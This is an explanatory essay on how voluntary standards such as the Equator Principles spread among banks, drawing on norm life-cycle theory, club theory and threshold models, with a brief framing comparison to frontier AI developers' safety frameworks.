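# How voluntary standards spread among competing firms, from the Equator Principles to frontier AI safety commitments

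## What the Equator Principles are and how they began

The Equator Principles are a set of environmental and social rules that banks apply when they lend for large projects such as dams, mines, pipelines and power stations. Ten banks launched them in June 2003, and more than 120 banks and other lenders follow them today. By signing, a bank promises to find out how a project will affect the people and land around it before lending, and to refuse the loan if the client will not meet the rules. The Principles are a voluntary standard, which is a written rule for conduct that firms adopt without any legal duty to do so. An adopter is a firm that has formally signed up to such a standard, whether or not it complies.

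Scholars of international politics define a norm as a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave. A norm cascade, a concept from a theory first developed for states, is the stage at which adoption speeds up because others have already adopted the norm. A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. People compare banks with AI developers because in both industries a few firms that compete intensely can seriously harm outsiders, and each fears that being cautious will lose it business to a less careful competitor. The banks have also used their standard for more than twenty years, while AI developers began publishing frameworks only in 2023.

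### Why a lender cares whether the project gets built

A company usually repays a bank loan out of everything it earns. In project finance, the bank lends for one large project, and repayment depends on the revenue that project earns once it is running. The lender has little or no claim on the other assets of the sponsor, the company behind the project. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private business in developing countries, explained this reliance on project revenue at the launch of the Principles (IFC 2003).

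Suppose banks lend $700 million towards a $1 billion oil pipeline, to be repaid from the pipeline's income. If villagers block the route, or a court suspends the permit during construction, there is no income to repay the loan. Interest builds up, and the banks' collateral is a half-built pipeline. If the oil company had borrowed the money itself, it would still owe the debt and could repay it with income from its other oil fields.

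Few banks want to carry that risk alone. A lead arranger examines the project, negotiates the terms and gathers a syndicate, a group of banks that share the loan. Amalric (2005), in *The Equator Principles*, argued that once banks with a large share of the market insist on a rule, an arranger who ignores it has fewer partners to call on and may find it cheaper to make the project comply. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil project lending faces new environmental litmus test* (2003) stated that, in theory, even one signatory in the syndicate is enough to bring an entire pipeline or oil field under the rules. But an arranger with plenty of other lenders can leave the signatory out.

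A bank that lent to an unpopular dam could also lose consumer banking customers, which is why campaigners protested at branches. The consumer business could be far larger than project finance. In 2006, project finance at the Royal Bank of Scotland, then the world's largest project lender, was about one thirty-seventh the size of its consumer banking, according to Wright's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Environmental Governance in International Banking*, which draws on interviews with the bankers involved.

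### Dams, mines and pipelines

Until the mid-1990s, campaigners mostly targeted public lenders, with some success. After the long fight over the Narmada Dam in India, the World Bank and similar lenders grew reluctant to finance big dams, and private financiers took their place.

The World Bank stayed out of the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze, a project that would displace more than a million people. Wright describes a board-level decision to "disengage", while Probe International (2008), a campaign group, wrote that the Bank refused to become involved. The common description of a withdrawal may therefore overstate how involved the Bank ever was. In May 1996 the US Export-Import Bank, which supports American exporters, turned down Caterpillar and two other firms that hoped to sell equipment for the dam. The bank's president said the information from China did not establish that the project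 met the bank's environmental guidelines (Multinational Monitor, 1996).

The dam went ahead anyway. Export credit agencies from Canada, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Brazil financed it, mostly to help their countries' firms sell equipment, and Western investment banks sold bonds for Chinese state banks. Friends of the Earth accused Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley of using those bonds to disguise support for the dam. The investment banks either denied it or said that the Chinese banks had promised to spend the money on other things. The campaigners concluded that World Bank safeguards had little effect when borrowers could raise money elsewhere.

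Campaigners turned to commercial banks, and ABN Amro of the Netherlands was an early target. In 1995 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and its Indonesian counterpart began a campaign over the bank's financing of a Freeport-McMoRan copper and gold mine in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. The mine was dumping thousands of tons of waste into a river that communities downstream depended on. Herman Mulder, the bank's head of group risk management, met the campaigners and eventually offered to sell the bank's share. They asked him not to, because they feared that a lender with lower standards would take ABN Amro's place. They had already lost one channel of influence when the World Bank Group stopped insuring the mine.

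By 2002 campaigners were targeting most of the big project lenders. WestLB of Germany faced criticism over the OCP heavy-oil pipeline in Ecuador. Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland faced boycotts over a paper company that campaigners linked to deforestation in Indonesia. The Rainforest Action Network was organising demonstrations against Citigroup and buying full-page newspaper advertisements.

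### Nine banks in London

By 2001, ABN Amro had a forestry policy and said that it applied World Bank standards to oil and mining projects in developing countries, but its rivals did not. According to Mulder, whose account Wright retells, ABN Amro was bidding to arrange the finance for an oil project in Venezuela when an American bank offered the money without those conditions and won the deal. Mulder happened to have breakfast the next day with Peter Woicke, the head of IFC, and told him about it. Woicke suggested bringing the project lenders together. The story is neat and rests on one man's memory, but Chris Lendrum, a senior Barclays banker, also presented the Principles as a chance to formalise what his bank already did alongside "other leading banks".

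Nine banks met at ABN Amro's London offices in October 2002. ABN Amro, Barclays, WestLB and IFC began by describing projects that had gone wrong. Suellen Lazarus of IFC later told the Oil & Gas Journal that it "was like an AA session", with most of those present at first denying they had a problem. Others who attended remembered it differently. Citigroup then proposed a common framework, and by the end of the day ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB had agreed to draft one, with Glen Armstrong of IFC as technical adviser.

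The four banks considered writing their own standards and covering only oil, gas and mining, but dropped both ideas. According to IJGlobal's *A matter of principal* (2004), they concluded that original standards would take years and that they needed a "neutral" text, one that no single bank could claim. IFC's environmental and social policies were the obvious candidate. IFC had written them for private projects and used them for years, and they covered a wide range of industries. So the banks adopted IFC's way of sorting projects by risk and made its safeguard policies the standard for projects in poorer countries. One banker called IFC the "godfather" of the Principles. IFC later trained the banks' staff but took on no role in enforcing the Principles. In the founding text, the Equator Principles (2003), the banks declared that they were acting "without reliance on or recourse to IFC or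 the World Bank".

In January 2003, while the banks were drafting the principles, 102 non-governmental organisations published the Collevecchio Declaration, calling on financial institutions to disclose their lending portfolios and to finance nothing without the consent of local communities. According to Wright (2011), in *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights*, the banks wanted something narrower and left out most of these demands. They settled the draft in Düsseldorf that April, at a meeting of 17 banks according to IJGlobal's *Drawing the line*, or 21 according to the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

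The Principles were launched in Washington on 4 June 2003. IFC's announcement that day named the ten founding banks: ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup, Crédit Lyonnais, Credit Suisse, HVB, Rabobank, Royal Bank of Scotland, WestLB and Westpac. Together they had underwritten about $14.5 billion of syndicated project loans in 2002, roughly 30 per cent of the world market. Banks that broke the rules faced no penalties. "The public arena will be the judge," Woicke told IJGlobal. The Rainforest Action Network's *First-Ever Banking Principles Won't Protect Environment* (2003) took the launch as proof that banks were "feeling the heat", but complained that the Principles did not settle whether banks would keep investing in destructive projects.

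### One loan under the current rules

The fourth and current version is the Equator Principles (2020), or EP4. An imaginary example is an $800 million copper mine in Peru with a signatory bank as lead arranger.

The bank first sorts the project by risk. Category A is for projects whose possible harms are significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B is for projects whose possible harms are limited, few, and mostly reversible and confined to the site. Category C is for projects with minimal or no harm. An open-pit mine that displaces a village and takes water from a river would almost certainly fall in category A.

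The client must then carry out an environmental and social impact assessment that covers human rights and climate change risks. If the mine will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, the client must also compare it with lower-emission alternatives. An independent consultant reviews the assessment for the bank. The client bears most of the cost, as Amalric pointed out about the 2003 rules, but the bank also spends staff time and loses the profit from any deal it has to turn down.

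The standards a project must meet depend on the country. Designated countries are those that belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and also appear on the World Bank's high-income list. Peru is not designated, so the mine must meet IFC's Performance Standards, which replaced the older safeguard policies in 2006, and the World Bank Group's guidelines on environment, health and safety. In Chile, which is designated, the main test would be Chilean law, though the bank would still have to consider whether any of IFC's standards could serve as guidance on particular risks. According to the Equator Principles website, designation is a proxy, and the banks do not themselves assess how well a country protects its people and environment.

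Next the client draws up a management plan and, where the project falls short of the standards, an action plan to close the gaps. It must consult the affected communities in their own language and set up a channel for complaints. If the mine would move Indigenous people off their traditional land, IFC's standards call for their free, prior and informed consent, but consent can stand even if some individuals or sub-groups object. If it is unclear whether the client has obtained consent, the bank decides whether to accept the case as a "justified deviation".

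The plans then become covenants in the loan contract, which gives the voluntary standard legal force, but only against the client. The bank can hold the mining company to its promises, while the villagers gain no rights against the bank. If the company breaks a covenant, the bank works with it to fix the breach. If they don't fix it within an agreed grace period, the bank may declare the loan in default but is not obliged to. Independent experts monitor the mine for the life of the loan.

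If a client refuses to comply at the outset, the bank must not lend. Each bank makes that decision alone, because a joint boycott could breach competition law. In practice, banks turn clients away only as a last resort, since any client can comply "with sufficient willingness and time", according to the guidance on the website. Every year the bank must publish how many project loans it closed, broken down by category, sector, region and type of country, and state whether each group had an independent review. It also supplies the names of projects for publication if the clients agree. Outsiders will struggle to observe how many clients the bank turned away, because the required figures cover only completed deals. The central office acknowledges on the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page that it does not verify what the banks send in.

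### From 2003 to EP4

The founding version was much narrower. It covered only direct loans to projects that cost $50 million or more, and it did not require banks to report. The 2006 revision cut the threshold to $10 million, covered banks that only advise on project finance, and introduced yearly public reporting, which campaigners had pressed for. In 2013 the banks added bridge loans and large corporate loans tied to a particular project, so that a client could no longer avoid the rules by borrowing as a company. EP4, which has bound all signatories since October 2020, extended the rules to some refinancing and acquisitions and added the assessments of climate risk and human rights. Signatories must now have an independent reviewer check a sample of their deals at least once every three years.

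The banks formed the Equator Principles Association in 2010 and replaced it in January 2024 with a company, Equator Principles Limited. Its secretariat is small, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time posts, and each signatory pays £7,500 a year, according to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* page. After the departures of 2024, the official list has 126 financial institutions, including export credit agencies as well as banks. Sweden's export credit agency, EKN, signed on 24 September 2026 (Equator Principles news page, 2026).

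## The view that standards spread among firms as norms spread among states

In 1859, no law required armies to spare enemy surgeons. States later accepted that rule, although no authority above them could impose it. Banks likewise signed the Equator Principles without any law requiring them to. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposes an explanation of how norms spread among states, and later writers have applied it to companies. In this account, a norm goes through a "norm life cycle" of emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people promote the norm at each stage, for different reasons and by different methods.

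Their evidence came mostly from women's suffrage and the laws of war. To establish that a norm exists, they looked for states that tried to justify breaking it. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept land mines in South Korea but felt it had to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines. A norm in this sense can exist even while some of the states that acknowledge it break it, so counting the states that accept a norm does not show how many follow it.

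### How a norm becomes a habit

In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade the rest of their community to share their strong views about how it should behave. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink argued that such people's actions are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Norm entrepreneurs can also be pursuing interests, as suffragists were when they sought political power for women, but the suffragists first had to persuade most women that having the vote was in their interest.

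Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and their success depends a lot on the words they choose. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Breaking standards of good behaviour can also help. Suffragettes broke windows, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike to challenge those standards.

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build one, as Dunant did. Others use an existing organisation, whose other purposes shape the norm. At the World Bank, for example, many economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. Before a norm can spread widely, someone usually has to write it into formal rules, so that everyone knows what counts as a breach. Women's suffrage, however, began to spread widely without any international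 rules.

Once enough states have accepted a norm, they press the remaining states to accept it, as do international organisations and networks of campaigners. Finnemore and Sikkink said norms spread in this second stage through socialization, meaning deliberate pressure on outsiders to behave as the group does. They thought "contagion" too passive a metaphor. Governments praise and censure each other, sometimes adding sanctions or incentives, while outside bodies monitor compliance. The Red Cross helped states teach the Geneva rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicised information about violations.

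Finnemore and Sikkink gave three reasons why a government that never cared about a norm would come to follow it. The first is legitimacy. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so a bad name abroad weakens it at home. The second is that governments want to show that they belong, and the third is that leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. All three motives depend on identity. When enough states have adopted a norm, following it becomes part of being a "liberal" or a "European" state, and a government that sees itself that way gains a reason to comply. The research behind the third reason was on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that it is difficult to generalise from it to states.

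In the third stage, people stop arguing about the norm. Few now debate whether women should vote or whether armies may attack medics. Norms reach this stage mostly because professions and bureaucracies train recruits to take them for granted, and partly through repetition. People's motives for complying then hardly matter, since someone who never considers breaking a rule is not really choosing to follow it. This makes an internalized norm powerful but hard to observe.

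Many norms never get this far. Many women's suffrage organisers also ran a powerful campaign for temperance, which failed to win enough support to spread. Finnemore and Sikkink collected several suggestions about why some norms spread and others don't. Norms seem to spread more easily when they are clear and specific, when they resemble norms that people already accept, and when admired states hold them. It also seems to help if they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when few steps separate the act from the injury.

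### When a norm tips

The tipping point is the level of adoption after which a cascade begins. Finnemore and Sikkink offered two hypotheses about it and called both tentative.

Finnemore and Sikkink's first suggestion was that tipping rarely happens before about one-third of states have adopted a norm. For women's suffrage they relied on a statistical study by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which placed the threshold in 1930. By then twenty states, about a third of the total, had given women the vote, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so with no domestic pressure. Support for a ban on land mines spread much faster. Sixty states,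 about a third, supported one by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty by December.

If the twenty states that had adopted suffrage by 1930 were a third of the total, about sixty states existed then. Adding the forty-eight later adopters gives sixty-eight, so some of the later adopters probably did not exist in 1930. A new state writing its first constitution is in a different position from an old one giving way to its peers. The fraction also depends on who belongs to the group. States are fairly easy to list, but with companies somebody has to decide whether to count all banks, all banks that lend to projects, or only the largest twenty.

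The second hypothesis is that some states matter more than others. A critical state is one without which the norm would fail to achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because both produced them, while a country that neither made nor used mines was not. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A norm can cascade without the support of every critical state, as this one did even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

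Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict where and when one would. The one-third threshold is a pattern drawn from a few cases, and researchers identify tipping points in hindsight. A norm that stalls at a fifth of states would not refute the theory, because Finnemore and Sikkink expected many norms to fail. The claim about why states adopt norms is easier to test. If a cascade has begun, late adopters should join without the local pressure that moved the early ones.

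### From states to companies

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, and in a footnote they treated direct pressure on companies as an exception, citing a campaign against the clamshell containers in which McDonald's sold its sandwiches. Fifteen years later Sikkink co-edited a book that included a chapter on companies, *Business and human rights*. In it Deitelhoff and Wolf (2013) argued that companies can change from norm violators into norm entrepreneurs, first committing themselves to human rights norms and then promoting them to others. They explained the change by a shift in power. In the 1990s business gained influence in many regions through privatisation and freer markets, while the capacity of governments stagnated or shrank. Campaigners and international bodies then asked companies to provide protection that states could not or would not provide.

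ABN Amro's history seems to fit this view, since the bank went from being a campaign target in 1995 to hosting the London meeting in 2002. The Principles also put banks in the position Deitelhoff and Wolf describe, because a loan covenant can require borrowers to meet international standards in a country where the government does not enforce any.

Segerlund made the broadest case for applying the life cycle to firms. *Making Corporate Social Responsibility an International Concern* (2007) treated corporate social responsibility as a single new norm, that companies should protect human and labour rights wherever they do business. It followed the norm from the 1970s through the work of five non-governmental organisations, which Segerlund regarded as its norm entrepreneurs. In her account, they persuaded enough people for initiatives to multiply from the mid-1990s, which she called the cascade.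 The later book version, *Making Corporate Social Responsibility a Global Concern* (2010), placed the campaign against Nike in the same period. Segerlund was more careful about the last stage, internalization. She saw actors clustering around a few initiatives, which she called "norm consolidation", and thought this could be a sign that the stage was starting.

Ten new codes may have few signatories between them, so a cascade of initiatives does not necessarily mean that many firms are adopting them. For the UN Global Compact, the companies that join can be counted. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed it to business leaders at Davos in January 1999, and it opened the following year. Companies that join endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and promise to report on their progress every year. The UN set no penalties for breaking the principles.

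Schönbeck's master's thesis, *A Clear Blue Sky for Corporations* (2012), applied the norm life cycle to the UN Global Compact. By Schönbeck's count, the Compact grew from 39 companies at its start in 2000 to 701 in 2004, 2,636 in 2008 and 6,330 in 2011, with 1,854 joining in 2011 alone. Schönbeck took this growth as a clear sign of a norm cascade.

The Compact's growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Anything that grows by a steady percentage adds more each year, even without a tipping point, and the Compact's percentage mostly fell. The total rose by about 170 per cent in 2001, 60 per cent in 2004 and 30 per cent in 2010, before growth picked up to about 40 per cent in 2011. The series shows no obvious tipping point. The totals are also running sums of each year's joiners, so they cannot show whether any companies left. And 6,330 companies is far fewer than a third of the world's companies.

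Schönbeck did not think that companies had internalized the Compact. Shell and Nike were among the first to join, and both faced accusations of breaking its principles, Shell over environmental damage and Nike over labour and human rights. Critics called such membership "bluewashing", after the UN's colour. Human Rights Watch wanted the Compact to be binding, or at least monitored. In January 2000 CorpWatch, a group that investigates companies, published a rival Citizens Compact, whose first principle was that corporate conduct mattered too much to leave to voluntary standards. People still disagreed about what the norm should be, so it was not yet taken for granted.

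Both sides in that quarrel had norm entrepreneurs, and Finnemore and Sikkink offered little in their original theory to explain why one set should beat the other. Schönbeck's answer was power, by which she meant money, reputation and access to the people who decide. Business representatives attended many of the preparatory meetings for the Compact, while few campaigners were invited. The International Chamber of Commerce welcomed Annan's proposal but warned that it would resist any "formal prescriptive rules".

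Something similar happened in project finance, where the banks left out most of the demands in the Collevecchio Declaration. In both cases, the version that spread was the one its future adopters preferred. Deitelhoff and Wolf's idea therefore has a downside, because a company that becomes a norm entrepreneur also gets a say in how much the norm will require of it.

### How banks could talk themselves into change

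In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied what happens after a bank signs the Equator Principles, and in particular whether a promise made for show can end up changing the bank. Between March 2009 and August 2011 they conducted 42 interviews with 34 people, including campaigners, consultants, journalists, and bankers at firms that had and had not adopted the principles. They also collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010, including bank reports, campaigners' publications and press articles. They broke these texts into 3,921 story elements and tracked which kinds of story appeared each year.

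Three narratives emerged. Bankers described the Principles as a success. In their account, the Principles had spread fast because environmental damage also damages the loan and the bank's reputation, so clients, banks and society all gained from them. The bankers still wanted to bring in everyone else, especially in China and India, to create a "level playing field".

Campaigners argued that banks had signed because it was easy, requiring only a press release, and had then carried on much as before. They said it was time for the banks to do what they had promised.

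The third narrative, commitment, again came from the banks, but it took up the campaigners' subject. Banks now wrote about the policies they had introduced, the staff they would train and the information they would publish. Haack and colleagues wrote that the banks had begun to sing "their critics' song".

The failure narrative was strongest before 2007, and the commitment narrative grew after that. Among 269 articles in the general and trade press, the share with a negative tone rose from 45 per cent in 2003 to 65 per cent in 2004, but had fallen to 31 per cent by 2010. Haack and colleagues wrote at one point that the commitment narrative had replaced the other two, but this overstates their results, because banks kept telling the success story throughout.

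They called the mechanism "moral entrapment". Suppose a bank signs a standard only to quieten its critics and changes nothing, which scholars call decoupling. The critics can now cite the standard against it. The bank can hardly reply that it never meant to comply, so it says that implementation takes time and announces a policy, training and a person in charge. That person may well believe in the work, and either way gains influence as it grows. One banker in such a job described carrying the campaigners' demands into the bank. Each announcement also gives outsiders a more exact promise to check. Managers who have repeated the promise in public feel embarrassed when someone points out the gap between the promise and the bank's conduct, and closing that gap may eventually be the easiest way to end the embarrassment.

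Some of the interviews support this. A campaigner said that banks usually rejected a demand at a meeting and came back some years later with a "very much watered down" version of it. Several people compared the Principles to a Trojan horse that had brought the first sustainability specialists into the banks. The strongest support came from bankers whose employers had not signed. They worried that the Principles "may get out of control", which suggests that they did not think signing was an empty gesture.

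But this evidence covers only what people said. Haack and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show that criticism had caused the banks to change their story, and had no direct evidence of changed conduct at any individual bank. The Trojan horse story came almost entirely from interviews and appeared only twice in the documents. The timing may also reflect the 2006 revision, which required yearly reports. Banks then had to write about implementation whatever they believed, and the sample included bank reports.

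If the mechanism is real, strict entry conditions may make a standard less effective. Haack and colleagues argued that easy entry helped the Equator Principles because it drew in many banks that critics could then hold to their commitments. Tougher conditions might have limited the Principles to a small group of banks that needed them least.

### The Equator Principles, stage by stage

The first stage fits the banks well. The Rainforest Action Network and Friends of the Earth were classic norm entrepreneurs, and their protests at bank branches served roughly the same purpose as the suffragettes' window-breaking. Because a loan is several steps removed from a flooded village, the campaigners also had to persuade people to see the lender as one of the causes, and they succeeded. IFC was the standing organisation, with work of its own besides promoting the norm. The banks borrowed its safeguard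 policies, so the norm was already written, in terms that a development lender had chosen.

The bankers themselves fit this view less clearly. Mulder of ABN Amro went to IFC after losing a deal, and a bank that already bears a cost has an interest in seeing its rivals bear it too. Such self-interest is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's theory. They argued against treating norms and self-interest as opposites, and described norm entrepreneurs as shrewd calculators. But if self-interested adoption also counts as following a norm, a list of who joined cannot show which motive led them to join.

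In the cascade stage, the model of how norms spread among states fits firms only with two substitutions. The first replaces state identity with market position. A state belongs to international society more or less automatically, but a bank belongs to the circle of leading project lenders only as long as it wins deals and other banks want to share them. When one adopter wrote that "almost all big names in project finance have signed up", it was telling outsiders about rank. The second substitution replaces critical states with the large lead arrangers. The Principles started with strong support by that measure, since the ten founders already held a large share of the market.

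Clients and campaigners also take the place of citizens in this view. A bad reputation abroad hurts a government because it needs the consent of its own people. A bank has no citizens, so a bad reputation has to hurt it through companies that might borrow elsewhere, consumers who might close their accounts, and campaigners who can alert both. BankTrack, a network that campaign groups founded in 2004 to monitor the banks' project lending, took on something like the role of the Red Cross. But campaigners have to choose their targets, and a household name with branches is a much better target than a lender the public has never heard of, so this pressure is patchier than pressure from citizens.

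Legitimacy is also easier to measure in money for firms than for states. When it means keeping customers and getting invited into syndicates, an economist can describe how a standard spreads without mentioning norms. In a threshold model, for example, each firm joins when enough others have joined to make joining worthwhile, and adoption can speed up without anyone's beliefs changing.

Holdouts weaken a lending standard more than they weakened the land-mine ban, and this difference matters more than either substitution. The ban survived without the United States because every state that gave up its mines made some ground safer, even if others kept theirs. A bank that refuses to finance a dam achieves much less if another lender steps in, as lenders did at the Three Gorges. A lending standard can work despite holdouts only if they are too few or too small to finance the project themselves.

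The evidence for the third stage is mixed. By 2008 the UN's trade and development body judged that "no major project is likely to be financed today" without the Principles. Banks had specialist staff, many of them trained by IFC, and lawyers were writing the requirements into loan contracts. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a rule to become a habit in this way. Yet a banker at one adopting bank told Haack and colleagues that the Principles were in many cases greenwashing, and recalled that another adopting bank was surprised to hear that its project finance staff needed environmental training.

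Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle has no stage in which adopters abandon a norm, though they did allow that new norms can emerge and compete with established ones. Their distinction between conforming to a norm and internalizing it still gives a way to tell the two kinds of adopter apart. After campaigners had gone quiet and membership had stopped bringing in business, bankers who had come to take the Principles for granted would keep following them, while those who were only keeping up with their peers would decide based on what their peers did.

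## The view that firms join because it pays

In the second view of why voluntary standards spread, each firm compares what it would earn by joining with what joining would cost, and joins if the gain is larger. A bank can therefore sign the Equator Principles even if nobody who works there believes that lenders owe something to the people who live beside a dam. Amalric applied this view to the banks within two years of the Principles' launch, assuming they had signed to increase their value as companies.

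Amalric rated turning down profitable deals as the highest cost to a bank and sorting projects by risk as the lowest. The benefits were harder to determine.

### What a bank might gain

Writers on the Principles mention reputation more than any other benefit. Amalric defined a bank's reputation risk as the probability that campaigners will target it, multiplied by what the campaign would cost. Suppose a bank with branches in every town has a one in five chance of facing a campaign that would cost it $50 million. Its risk is $10 million. A specialist lender unknown to the public might have a one in fifty chance of losing $5 million, a risk of $100,000. If signing halves the chance of a campaign, it is worth $5 million to the first bank and $50,000 to the second. A good reputation can also help with hiring. IJGlobal listed attracting and keeping talented young staff among the early adopters'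 reasons for signing.

Banks also gain if fewer projects stop before repaying their loans. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, counted this among the reasons to sign, and the Equator Principles website lists lower credit risk and fewer delays as benefits of membership. A bank gets this benefit whatever its rivals do, but it could get it without signing, by sending its own consultants to examine a mine. The benefit is therefore a better explanation for why banks check projects than for why they join a standard.

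There is some evidence that lending became safer after banks signed. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, examined commercial loans from Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and J.P. Morgan, which adopted the Principles between 2003 and 2006. It compared changes in these banks' loan spreads, the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, with changes at lenders that adopted later or never. Spreads fell at the early adopters, and fell further where the bank had more experience of project finance or faced more competition. The result held for companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after it signed, so cleaner clients moving to those banks can't fully explain it. Amiram and colleagues inferred that stricter environmental terms had made the loans less risky and that competition made the banks share the saving with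 borrowers. A lower spread means less income from each loan, so the bank gains only if its losses and costs fall by more or it wins extra business.

Banks can also share the work of examining a project. A signatory that arranges a loan with three banks that have not signed is the only one that has promised to carry out the checks, but if all four have signed, they can divide the work. Contreras and colleagues argued that this gives signatories a reason to press their regular partners to join, and measured that pressure. Joining is also easier for those partners, because they have already seen how the checks work. China Development Bank, for example, began holding briefings on adoption after it started working more with Barclays.

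Banks probably save little by splitting the work, though. According to Contreras and colleagues, *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that hiring specialists and examining a project cost only a tiny fraction of the fee a bank earns for advising on the deal. These low costs help explain why so many banks were willing to sign.

Having rivals follow the same rules mattered most to the banks that campaigners were already watching. Those banks had to apply some standards to protect their reputations, while less exposed competitors could take the deals they refused. Amalric argued that a common rule would stop rivals from profiting from projects the exposed banks turned down, and would make sponsors improve their projects so that the exposed banks could accept more of them. Wright later described the growth in membership similarly, as a minority of exposed banks persuading less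 exposed competitors to bear some of the cost.

All of the ten founders except WestLB had large consumer businesses, as this argument predicts. But Amalric conceded that most of the fifteen banks that joined over the following year looked much the same. The two groups differed more in what they said. Five of the founders mentioned the importance of a joint industry standard, while none of the fifteen later adopters did. The later adopters stressed their commitment to social responsibility. This fits the view that the founders wanted to bind their rivals and the others wanted credit for joining. It also fits the spread of a norm, since the later adopters were talking about how a bank ought to behave.

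A less exposed bank gives up an advantage when it signs, so it needs a reason to do so. Amalric argued that a lead arranger who ignored the founders' rules would run short of partners. In June 2003 the law firm Norton Rose advised its corporate clients that arranging banks should consider how much appetite there would be for loans that did not meet the Principles. Another lawyer expected there would always be a market for banks that did not sign. Wright lends some support to that view, reporting that by 2010 the three largest project lenders, two Indian banks and one Taiwanese, were all outside the Principles.

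The last benefit is that voluntary standards can delay stricter law. Contreras and colleagues gave several reasons why banks would prefer a voluntary standard, including that a bank can wait to join until the benefits exceed the costs and that members can revise the rules as the market changes. Potoski and Prakash (2013) explained in *Green Clubs* that such programmes can reduce demand for regulation because people who worry about a problem may believe that somebody is already dealing with it.

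Preventing regulation was a weak motive for project lenders in 2003. No industry-wide law covered the environmental risks of bank lending, and a worldwide one would have required many governments to agree. If a law never came, banks that had not signed would benefit too. An industry might want a voluntary standard to prevent a law, but a single bank has little reason to pay for one if others will.

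### A reputation that members share

Potoski and Prakash used the economic theory of clubs to explain why firms might pay to join a voluntary standard. A club good is excludable, meaning the supplier can keep people from using it, but not rival, meaning one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A toll bridge is a club good until it gets crowded. The good name of a voluntary standard is another, because only signatories can call themselves members, and one bank's use of the name does not stop another from using it.

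According to this theory, some firms would behave better if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it, and some of those people would like to but can't tell which firms deserve it. They can use membership in a voluntary standard to identify those firms. Members' main cost is following the rules, since fees are usually small, and in return they share in the standard's reputation. Other people also benefit, for example from a cleaner river, whether or not they paid anything.

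A bank could announce its own policy instead, but outsiders have less reason to believe a promise that the bank can change whenever it likes. A shared name is also better known. Potoski and Prakash compared this with a language, which is more useful to learn when more people speak it. The comparison is limited, though, because a standard that every bank has signed does not help anyone pick out the better ones. Whoever writes the rules can make membership more impressive by making them stricter, but fewer firms will then find it worthwhile to join.

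Van 't Veld and Kotchen's *Green Clubs* turned this into a formal model with two opposing problems: crowding, in which each new member makes membership less distinctive, and free riding, in which firms leave environmental protection to others. Existing members worried about crowding would like a smaller club, but the public benefits from every firm that cleans up and would often prefer a larger one.

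ISO 14001, the most widely adopted environmental programme, certifies a site's system for managing its environmental effects. By 2010 it covered 250,000 sites in 155 countries. Potoski and Prakash found that firms in exporting countries were more likely to join when many firms in the countries they sold to had joined, which suggests they did so to please customers. Regulators can reward members too. A study that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for firms in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme for cutting toxic releases and rose by 8 per cent for other firms, although the agency had promised participants no special treatment.

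Larger rewards do not always attract more members. In *Government Clubs*, Nash found that the government programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies had designed them. If the generous programmes also demand the most, firms may still be acting out of self-interest, but then the reward alone is not enough to predict which firms will join.

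### When each firm waits for the others

Some of these benefits grow as more firms join, so a firm may want to wait until others have joined. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled what happens when everyone is in that position. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to any yes-or-no choice whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have made it. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before acting is worthwhile for that person.

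For a voluntary standard, let *b* be a firm's private benefit, which it gets however many others join. Let *s* be the extra gain from each existing member, *n* the number of members and *c* the cost of joining. The firm joins when

*b* + *s*·*n* > *c*

and its threshold is the smallest *n* for which this is true.

Suppose joining costs each of ten banks $1 million a year, and each existing member adds $100,000 to the value of joining. The keenest bank has a private benefit of $1.05 million, and the benefit falls by $100,000 with each bank, to $150,000 for the tenth. Their thresholds, meaning the number of existing members each needs before it will join, then run from 0 to 9. The first bank joins by itself because its private benefit exceeds the cost. The second now expects $950,000 plus $100,000, so it joins too. Each later bank also expects a total of $1.05 million when its turn comes, so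 all ten join.

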